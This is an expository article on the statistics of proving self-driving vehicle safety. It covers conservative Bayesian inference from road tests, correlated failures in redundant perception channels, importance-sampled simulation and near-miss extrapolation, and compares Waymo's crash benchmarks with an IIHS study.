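An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors seldom have grounds for that much detail, so they make some of it up. The invented details matter little when there are many failures to learn from, but after a test with no deaths, the answer may depend mostly on them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend.

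The assessor first chooses an engineering goal, ε, and states the probability, θ, that the vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than ε. In the main example, the goal is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers in 2013. The assessor also assumes that the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these beliefs. Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the fatality rate is within the required bound, p. If no one dies in the test, this least favourable prior assigns probability θ to a rate of exactly ε and probability 1 − θ to a rate just above p. The vehicle then either barely meets the goal or is barely too dangerous to accept, which makes the two possibilities as hard as possible to tell apart.

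After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the rate is within the bound:

P = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For P to be 95%, the odds in favour of the vehicle have to be 19 to 1. Solving for the distance gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

The table applies this formula to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its last column shows how confident each assessor would be after the shortest of the three tests.

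| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | Time for a 100-car fleet | Confidence after 69 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million | 3.2 years | 95% |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 12.5 years | 68% |
| 0.1 | 476 million | 22 years | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues give the distances for 0.9 and 0.1, and the other figures follow from their formula. If the assessor treats ε as zero, the two longer distances fall slightly, to 270 million and 472 million miles. An assessor who starts with even odds therefore needs almost the same distance as the classical test (275 million miles). The Bayesian figure is the probability, given the assessor's beliefs, that this particular fleet is within the bound, which classical confidence is not.

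The 69-million-mile test is weak because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing it without a death. The clean record only halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%, and an assessor who was 95% confident at the start would need no road test at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts the method, says that it could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high. If the evidence justifies only 50% confidence at the start, the same 69 million miles without a death leave a nearly one-in-three chance that the fleet is too dangerous.

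After a single death, the theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles to show an assessor with a prior confidence of 0.9 that the fleet is as safe as human drivers, compared with 435 million for the classical test. The least favourable prior now assumes that a vehicle that meets its goal has a fatality rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the goal was met. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the distance to about 920 million miles. An assessor would find it hard to justify choosing one floor over the other, so the method is much more useful for a record without deaths than for one with a death.

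An assessment is also conservative only for the question that the assessor asked. The prior that is least favourable for confidence in a bound is not the least favourable for the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that substituting one for the other makes the vehicle look safer than the evidence allows. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar problem with the test data. A log may record that a safety monitor failed without recording whether it missed a danger or intervened for no reason. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

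The method assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent, as the classical test does. It also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test runs. It works best where the requirements are modest. For a vehicle on a farm or an industrial site, a developer might aim for one failure in 10,000 miles and want to show that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. With a prior confidence of 0.9, this takes fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, instead of about 3,000.

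### What could justify 90% confidence in a learned component?

In the example with θ = 0.9, the assessor is 90% confident before any testing on public roads that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or verified safety subsystems.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight earlier types of similar vehicle that all met the goal would give a probability of 9/10 that the next type does too. Establishing at 95% confidence that the eight had met it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death for each type, or 220 billion in all. This would save about 200 million miles of testing on the ninth.

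A less ambitious goal is easier to justify. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the vehicle's fatality rate is at most half the human rate, the formula gives 137 million miles without a death, which is still half the classical distance. Checking that an earlier type had met this goal would take about 550 million miles. A large commercial fleet could drive that far, so a good record with earlier vehicles could eventually be useful evidence about later ones. But that record could not help with the first type, and later types would have to be similar enough for it to apply.

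Zhao and colleagues put more weight on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as a simple backup that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem with conventional methods. If it is enough to prevent accidents, it can make the whole vehicle far more reliable than its learned components. Littlewood and Strigini had already recommended keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, partly because such subsystems are easier to assess.

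But something has to trigger the backup when it is needed. Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which the main system proposes a movement, a checker allows or rejects it, and a fallback takes over if necessary. In their example, the checker receives the vehicle's speed, the proposed path and the tracks of relevant objects. If those tracks come from the same perception system that plans the drive, any pedestrian that system misses will also be absent from the checker's input. Verifying the checker's logic would not solve this. A checker with its own sensors and a simple rule, such as braking for any solid object ahead, would depend less on the main system, but it would not recognise that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

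An assessor can also test the checker directly by recording its decisions and judging afterwards whether they were right. This is fairly easy when the checker allows a movement, because the assessor can see what happened next. When the checker intervenes, the vehicle brakes, and a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The assessor then has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model used. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, the checker makes 50,000 decisions in one kind of driving and gets four wrong, missing two dangers and intervening needlessly twice. By the classical method, the two misses show with 95% confidence that the checker misses a danger in no more than about one decision in 8,000. This bound is useful but much weaker than the belief in the example with θ = 0.9.

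In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described justifying strong enough prior beliefs as an unsolved problem, and in 2020 they wrote that it still required investigation. Their figure of 69 million miles therefore shows how much test driving an assessor could save with very good evidence about the design, but not that such evidence exists for any vehicle with learned components.

### When two channels fail together

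Redundancy seems to reduce the required testing much more. Suppose a vehicle has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. Testing each channel separately would take tens of thousands of pedestrians, while testing the pair directly to the same standard would take about 300 million.

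The reduction in miles depends almost entirely on the two channels missing independently. If 1% of one channel's misses coincide with misses by the other, the pair fails once in a million times, which is 100 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. Testing each channel separately would give the same results whether or not they were.

Butler and Finelli show how wide the uncertainty can be. They consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each result. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails if at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

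Testing directly for coincident failures leads back to the original problem. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure, and engineers could easily take that result as confirmation that the versions were independent.

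Experiments have found that versions of a program can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. Two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million. Knight and Leveson found far more coincident failures than that, and rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the result. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can only study fairly unreliable programs, because better ones would not fail together often enough to be observed. Experiments therefore cannot establish independence for a system whose failures must be extremely rare.

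One reason for coincident failures is that separate teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also describe a cause that remains even when the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version is a sign that the input is hard and that the other version is more likely to fail too. If d is the probability that a version fails on a given input, and the two versions are otherwise independent, the probability that both fail is

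P(both fail) = (mean of d)² + variance of d

Suppose that 1% of street scenes are hard, and that each channel fails in 1% of the hard scenes and never in the others. Each channel then fails in one scene in 10,000 overall. Both fail together in one hard scene in 10,000, which is one scene in a million overall. This is the same hundredfold increase over the independent rate, although the channels share no mistake. If only 0.1% of scenes are hard and each channel fails in 10% of them, each channel's overall failure rate is unchanged, but the pair fails in one scene in 100,000.

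Redundancy still helps in these examples, because the pair is 10 to 100 times as reliable as one channel. Littlewood and Strigini conclude the same from experiments in which several versions of a program were more reliable than one, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Regulators can limit how much they rely on such claims. Guidance for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants with stricter targets also needed other safety systems.

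### Redundant perception in vehicles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formal model of careful driving cannot cover sensing errors. A planner can follow every rule and still cause a collision if the sensors miss another car. They therefore propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems should be able to detect any object. They claim that, with this redundancy, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a fatality rate of one per billion hours, compared with a billion hours of driving without it.

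Redundancy can shorten the test this much if the subsystems fail independently. Two such subsystems would together meet the target if each failed dangerously about once in 32,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this for one subsystem takes about 95,000 hours. But if 1% of one subsystem's failures coincided with the other's, the pair would fail about 300 times as often as the target allows. Subsystems that use different sensors, such as cameras and radar, should share fewer failures than two cameras would. The developer still has to measure how many they share, and rare combinations of weather, road and object are the hardest to find in recorded data.

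Gottschalk and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on neural networks that classified small images from standard research collections. They varied the networks' training data, design and random starting values, then measured the correlation between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.60.

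The researchers then tried to make the networks more independent by retraining groups of up to five with an objective that penalised shared errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional object, as a rough imitation of different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively. The groups still performed far worse than independent networks would have. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the networks made errors far more often than a road vehicle could be allowed to. The correlation might be higher or lower for the rare errors that matter on the road.

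For two channels with the same failure probability, p, and a correlation of r between their failures, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + rp(1 − p)

If each channel fails once in 10,000 times and the correlation is 0.60, the pair fails about once in 17,000 times, so the second channel adds very little. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the pair fails about once in a million times, whereas independent channels would fail together once in 100 million times. To stay within twice that independent rate, the correlation could be no higher than about 0.0001. Confirming by counting that the pair stays within this limit would take about 150 million trials without a joint failure, so a developer who has to prove independence this way loses most of the reduction in testing that redundancy seemed to offer.

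## Can simulation and chosen scenarios stand in for miles?

Developers can also test in a simulator, which can run faster than real time on many processors at once, and nobody gets hurt when the vehicle crashes. Testers choose what happens, so they don't have to wait for a child to run into the road. This can greatly shorten a test, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of real traffic, and developers have the least data to check that model in rare situations.

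### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws scenarios at random with the frequencies they have in real traffic and counts the failures. If the failure probability per run is θ, estimating it with a relative standard error of ε takes about

N ≈ 1 / (θε²)

runs, according to O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. For a probability of one in a million and a standard error of 10%, that is 100 million runs. The reason is the same as on the road: an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and each failure takes a million runs on average. Common failures are expensive too if the tester wants more precision. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a one-in-a-thousand event, which takes ten million samples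 to estimate to within 1%.

O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so a large computer with a thousand processors could simulate 100 million one-minute drives in a little over two days. But the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is only about one death in 220 million minutes of driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a rate that low to within 10% would take the same processors about 17 months, and the developer would have to start again after a significant software update.

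### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, and then correcting for the change. The tester draws scenarios from a chosen distribution q(x), called the proposal, instead of their real distribution p(x). With n runs, the estimate of the failure probability is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the vehicle fails in run i and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. A failure in a scenario that is 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

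Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, and the vehicle hits the child on 1% of those trips. The true failure probability is one in a million. The tester puts a child into half of the simulated trips, which is 5,000 times the real rate. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 include a child and about 100 end in a collision. The estimate is 100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of 10%. Plain simulation needs 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

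The ideal proposal would contain only failures, in proportion to their real frequency. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that it would give the exact answer, but that nobody can construct it without already knowing the failure probability. Testers therefore look for a good proposal by trial and error. In the cross-entropy method, they simulate a batch of scenarios, pick the most dangerous ones, shift the proposal towards them and repeat.

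*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) had already used importance sampling to test automated vehicles in lane changes. O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a neural network that drove on a simulated highway. They trained the surrounding drivers to imitate recorded traffic and counted the moments when the car came dangerously close to a collision. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many of these events as plain simulation. The gain was much smaller than in the example with the child, where the tester knew in advance what was dangerous.

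### When the test misses a kind of failure

Suppose the same vehicle also fails to recognise some objects that have fallen off trucks. Such an object lies in its path on one trip in 100,000, and the vehicle hits it on 10% of those trips. The true failure probability is now two in a million. The tester, who has not thought of fallen objects, runs the same 20,000 trips. In the 10,000 trips without a child, the chance of any collision with a fallen object is about 1%.

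So in 99% of such tests, the estimate stays near one in a million, half the true value, and the apparent standard error is still 10%. In the other 1%, the collision has a weight of 2, because trips without a child are only half as common in the test as on the road, and it raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The errors cancel out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the estimator unbiased, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get a result that is too low.

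In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues prove that the error can be large without showing in the results. In their theorem, a scenario is a single number, x, drawn from the standard bell curve, and the vehicle fails if x is very high or very low. The tester has found only the high failures and draws samples around them. If failures lie above 4 and below −3, the high ones have a probability of about 0.00003 and the low ones about 0.00135. The tester will almost never draw a low one, so the estimate will be more than 40 times too low.

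They also found this error in an experiment with two separate failure regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of them and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while its apparent error was mostly below 5%. A more flexible proposal distribution with two peaks worked well.

Arief and colleagues' remedy is to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. They train a neural network to separate failing scenarios from safe ones, then adjust it so that every scenario not known to be safe counts as a failure. In a simulation of one car following another, 10,000 plain runs produced no crashes. The new method needed about 1,000 runs, or under seven minutes of computing, to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

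The guarantee depends on the assumption that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is plausible for car-following, because a car ahead that brakes harder is more difficult to avoid. It is much harder to defend for learned perception, which might detect a pedestrian at 20 and 40 metres but miss the same person at 30.

### Testing a complete driving system

Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) developed a more powerful way to choose dangerous traffic. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to teach the surrounding vehicles when to challenge the automated one. They removed uneventful moments from the training data because these would otherwise obscure the few that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) use this method in the traffic simulator *TeraSim* and report that it makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times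 faster.

In about 6,000 episodes simulated with TeraSim, the planner in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 240 miles. That was about 2,000 times the human crash rate used for comparison.

The same research group repeated the exercise in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. This ratio is half that in the TeraSim paper, mainly because the human benchmark is 3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86.

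The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the simulated traffic. The drivers follow a model fitted to recorded human driving, but each has a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. The researchers adjust these probabilities until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. During a test, the program scores every vehicle near the automated one. It takes each manoeuvre that vehicle could make next, multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it leads to a crash, and adds up the results. The program makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the vehicle with the highest score. The weight of a lap is the product of p/q over all its time steps.

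This interactive traffic exposed several previously unknown faults. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes tried to plan a new path around an encroaching car and got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In TeraSim, the test vehicle braked to a stop when another car cut in front of it, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. The vehicle would have passed a test that ended after the cut-in.

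The estimated crash rates are harder to interpret. In both studies, the researchers gave the planner the true positions of all nearby objects instead of making it detect them with cameras and other sensors. A system that cannot detect wheelchair users would therefore have passed as easily as one that can. Autoware also crashed so often that plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A vehicle with the human crash rate would need 33 million miles to crash that many times, so the experiments do not show how well the method measures the crash rate of a system that rarely crashes.

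A rare failure could also escape this test in the same way as the fallen objects. The program estimates the chance of a crash with a model of a human driver in place of the automated vehicle, so it will not emphasise a situation that people handle easily, even if the software handles it badly. To limit such errors, Liu and colleagues include ordinary behaviour in the proposal, but a weakness that shows up only in ordinary traffic would still appear no more often than in plain simulation.

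Newer simulators generate the camera images as well as the traffic, so they could be used to test the whole system. Sun and colleagues find that these generative models look realistic but often get the interactions between road users wrong, and that they violate physics more often the longer a simulation runs. Liu and colleagues still describe simulating human driving accurately over long periods as a significant challenge.

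### What a pass rate means

Many developers use scenario-based testing instead of trying to simulate traffic in its natural proportions. They compile a catalogue of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, and vary the speeds and distances in each. The tests can take place in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads.

Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware this way, on 14 driving skills with 33 to 99 cases each. It passed every case for six of the skills, but failed 79% of the cases in which a person crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The researchers left out trivial cases, chose more cases from the difficult end, and counted a case as a failure if any of three runs ended in a collision, so the 79% is not an estimate of how often Autoware would hit people who cross in front of it.

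To turn such results into a failure rate, a tester has to weight each scenario by how often it occurs on the road. With n kinds of scenario, the integral in Zhao and colleagues' paper on scenario-based testing becomes a sum:

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

where θᵢ is the failure probability within scenario i and Opᵢ is that scenario's share of real driving. If the tester has favoured hard cases within a scenario, θᵢ needs the same correction as in importance sampling.

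Suppose a catalogue contains only two scenarios, with 1,000 tests each. A car cutting in makes up 1% of real scenarios, and the vehicle fails one test. A child running out from behind a van makes up one in 100,000, and the vehicle fails 100 tests. The overall pass rate is about 95%, and the two scenarios together cause 11 failures per million real scenarios. If engineers eliminate the failures in the child scenario, the pass rate rises to 99.95%, but the real failure rate falls only from 11 to 10 per million. The repair may still be the right priority, since hitting a child is far worse than most collisions with a car.

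The sum must also include scenarios missing from the catalogue. If they make up only 0.01% of driving and the vehicle fails in a tenth of them, they add another 10 failures per million. The missing scenarios may be ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Even for finding faults, random driving is sometimes faster than a catalogue of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues consider a fault that occurs in only one kind of scenario. If a catalogue of 100 scenarios gives each the same number of tests, that scenario receives 1% of them. The catalogue then finds the fault about 100 times as quickly as random driving if the scenario makes up 0.01% of real driving, but random driving is 20 times as quick if the scenario makes up 20%.

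Much of the research on difficult scenarios aims to find failures rather than measure how often they happen. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare, high-risk driving situations, 87 of which proposed ways to identify or generate them. These methods can greatly improve a vehicle, but their results must be weighted by how often each situation occurs on the road before they can support a claim about the vehicle's failure rate.

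### From near misses to crashes

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, both on the road and in simulation. A common measure of a near miss is the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their current speed and direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of short times does not directly give the probability of a crash. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict floods higher than any on record, provides a way to extrapolate from near misses to that probability.

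*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the method to simulated traffic. Its researchers collect the encounters with a short time to collision, fit a curve to how quickly they become rarer as the time shrinks, and extend the curve to zero, where the crash occurs. For the curve they use, the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that a near miss becomes a crash is

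P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the time below which an encounter counts as a near miss, σ describes how widely the near misses are spread, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

The answer depends heavily on ξ. The table uses invented values of 1.5 seconds for u and 0.2 seconds for σ.

| Shape of the tail, ξ | Crashes per million near misses |
|---|---|
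| 0.1 | 3,700 |
| 0 | 550 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 near misses, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data could barely distinguish one row from the next. More near misses would narrow the range. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value theory to encounters recorded by Waymo vehicles' sensors, and also notes that the method needs an adequate sample.

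The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, and a larger sample cannot correct for this where it is wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a vehicle that detects every hazard but sometimes brakes late, because the same delay causes close calls and collisions. But a vehicle that doesn't detect a wheelchair user does not brake at all, so unless it happens to miss the person narrowly, its record may contain few close calls before the first collision. Its near misses would mostly come from late braking, and extrapolating from them would reveal little about its blind spot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar objection to using disengagements as a substitute for accidents.

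The developer can check the link by comparing predicted crashes with real ones, if there are enough real crashes. This may work for minor collisions. For deaths, the developer would also need to know what proportion of crashes are fatal, which may differ between automated vehicles and human drivers.

### How wrong can the simulator be?

All these methods reduce the error from having too few runs, but they cannot correct a simulator that models the road inaccurately. O'Kelly and colleagues state that their estimated probability is meaningful only to the extent that the frequencies of road conditions and driver behaviour can be learned from data. Those data are mostly of ordinary driving, with very little of what happens just before a fatal crash. They also come from people driving among other people, so they contain little information about how people react to an automated vehicle.

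One way to check a simulator is to compare its crashes with real ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is not far safer or more dangerous than real traffic. But the researchers had tuned the drivers' errors to crash statistics, which explains some of the agreement. The comparison also covers only human drivers, so it cannot show whether the simulator reproduces the failures of an automated one.

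Another reply is to measure the gap between simulation and road directly. Zhao and colleagues break the difference between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into chance error in the simulation, chance error on the road, and the simulator's bias. More simulation runs reduce only the first of these. They propose accepting a simulator if, with a stated confidence, the two estimates differ by less than a set tolerance.

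In an invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence that the two rates differ by less than the tolerance of two percentage points is only 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it to 91%, which is still too low. The developers then improve the simulator, which now gives a rate of 2.9% and passes. A further 50,000 simulated runs give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points.

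That small margin applies only to the rate in the simulator. The test allowed the simulated and road rates to differ by up to two percentage points, so even if they stay within that tolerance, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. More generally, if the simulated and real failure rates may differ by up to Δ, no number of simulated runs can show that the real rate is below Δ.

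Δ is very hard to make small for rare failures. For example, a record of 10 million miles without a death is consistent with a simulator that predicts 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and with one that predicts 5. Counting deaths to tell which simulator is right would take about as many road miles as the simulation was meant to replace.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample will usually contain no failures when failures are rare, so a simulator that misses the same failures could pass a comparison with it. Justifying trust in the simulator requires further evidence about its physical models and how carefully its developers built it. They would combine this evidence with the test results in a Bayesian argument that nobody has yet worked out. They also recommend repeating the comparison after release, when the fleet has driven more real miles, and withdrawing the simulator's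 approval if the simulated and real results no longer agree.

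## What do the driverless miles driven so far show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so Waymo drove about 100 million miles in six months. It is now close to the 275 million miles that the shortest road test for deaths would require. Its record is long enough to establish a good deal about injuries, but not about deaths.

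### The injury record

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows the totals through June 2026. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from rates and percentages that Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
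| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small count, so the 95% figure needs a margin of error, which the Poisson distribution provides. The upper end of the 95% interval is the average, λ, at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three crashes or fewer:

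e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025

The solution, 8.8, is the upper end of the range. The lower end is 0.6, at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by 58, the number for human drivers, gives 1% to 15%, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The range for injury crashes of any severity is narrower, 79% to 85%, because there were more of them.

Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, because a fleet as dangerous as the benchmark would almost never have so few serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. The count of three could be slightly low, since Waymo uses police reports to classify serious injuries and omits a case if it cannot get the report in time. But even ten serious crashes would be 83% below the benchmark.

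The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo had one serious crash in Phoenix, where human drivers would have had nine or ten over the same distance, and two in the San Francisco area, where they would have had 33. It had none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The 100% reduction that Waymo lists for Atlanta is therefore weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there.

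Nearly half of the overall reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and reviews of individual crash reports suggest that another driver ran into the Waymo in most of these crashes.

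Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that their study of 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. A later paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types, and found the largest reduction at intersections, as in the latest figures. Between the 7.1-million-mile study and the latest figures, the overall reduction in injury crashes stayed near 80% while the mileage grew almost fortyfold.

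### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The 58 serious crashes and 1,024 injury crashes are estimates, so the result depends on how Waymo's researchers calculated them. They start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. They then make two adjustments and choose a unit to count, all of which affect the result.

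The first adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury. The researchers therefore divide the police count of human injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may vary by city. The researchers don't correct the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because no estimate exists for airbag crashes. Human drivers probably fail to report some of these too, in which case the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

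The other adjustment is for location, because crash rates are generally higher in the dense parts of a city, where a taxi service does much of its driving. The researchers divide the map into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. They cannot do the same for time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then collides with a human driver has the same rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. In the US in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing an automated fleet with the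 crash rate would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made a different comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, uses the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA for vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision. It covers July 2021 to December 2024.

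Many of the reports describe events that no human driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Waymo deals with this by focusing on more serious crashes and correcting the human count. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They kept the 159 crashes (22%) for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver.

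Waymo drove about 50 million such miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, with an interval from 68% to 89%, though this is based on only 14 crashes.

The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3–4% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The study also found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would produce, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

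San Francisco's results are the hardest to interpret because the benchmarks for human drivers differ so much there. The table compares the benchmarks that Waymo and IIHS use, in injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the 32% correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
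| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's and the IIHS's figures are almost the same for Phoenix and Los Angeles, although the two groups used different years and methods. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times the IIHS's. Much of the gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco during the study. Waymo's weighting should better reflect the streets its cars use. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that police reporting may be inconsistent between places, which could also help explain the weak result in San Francisco.

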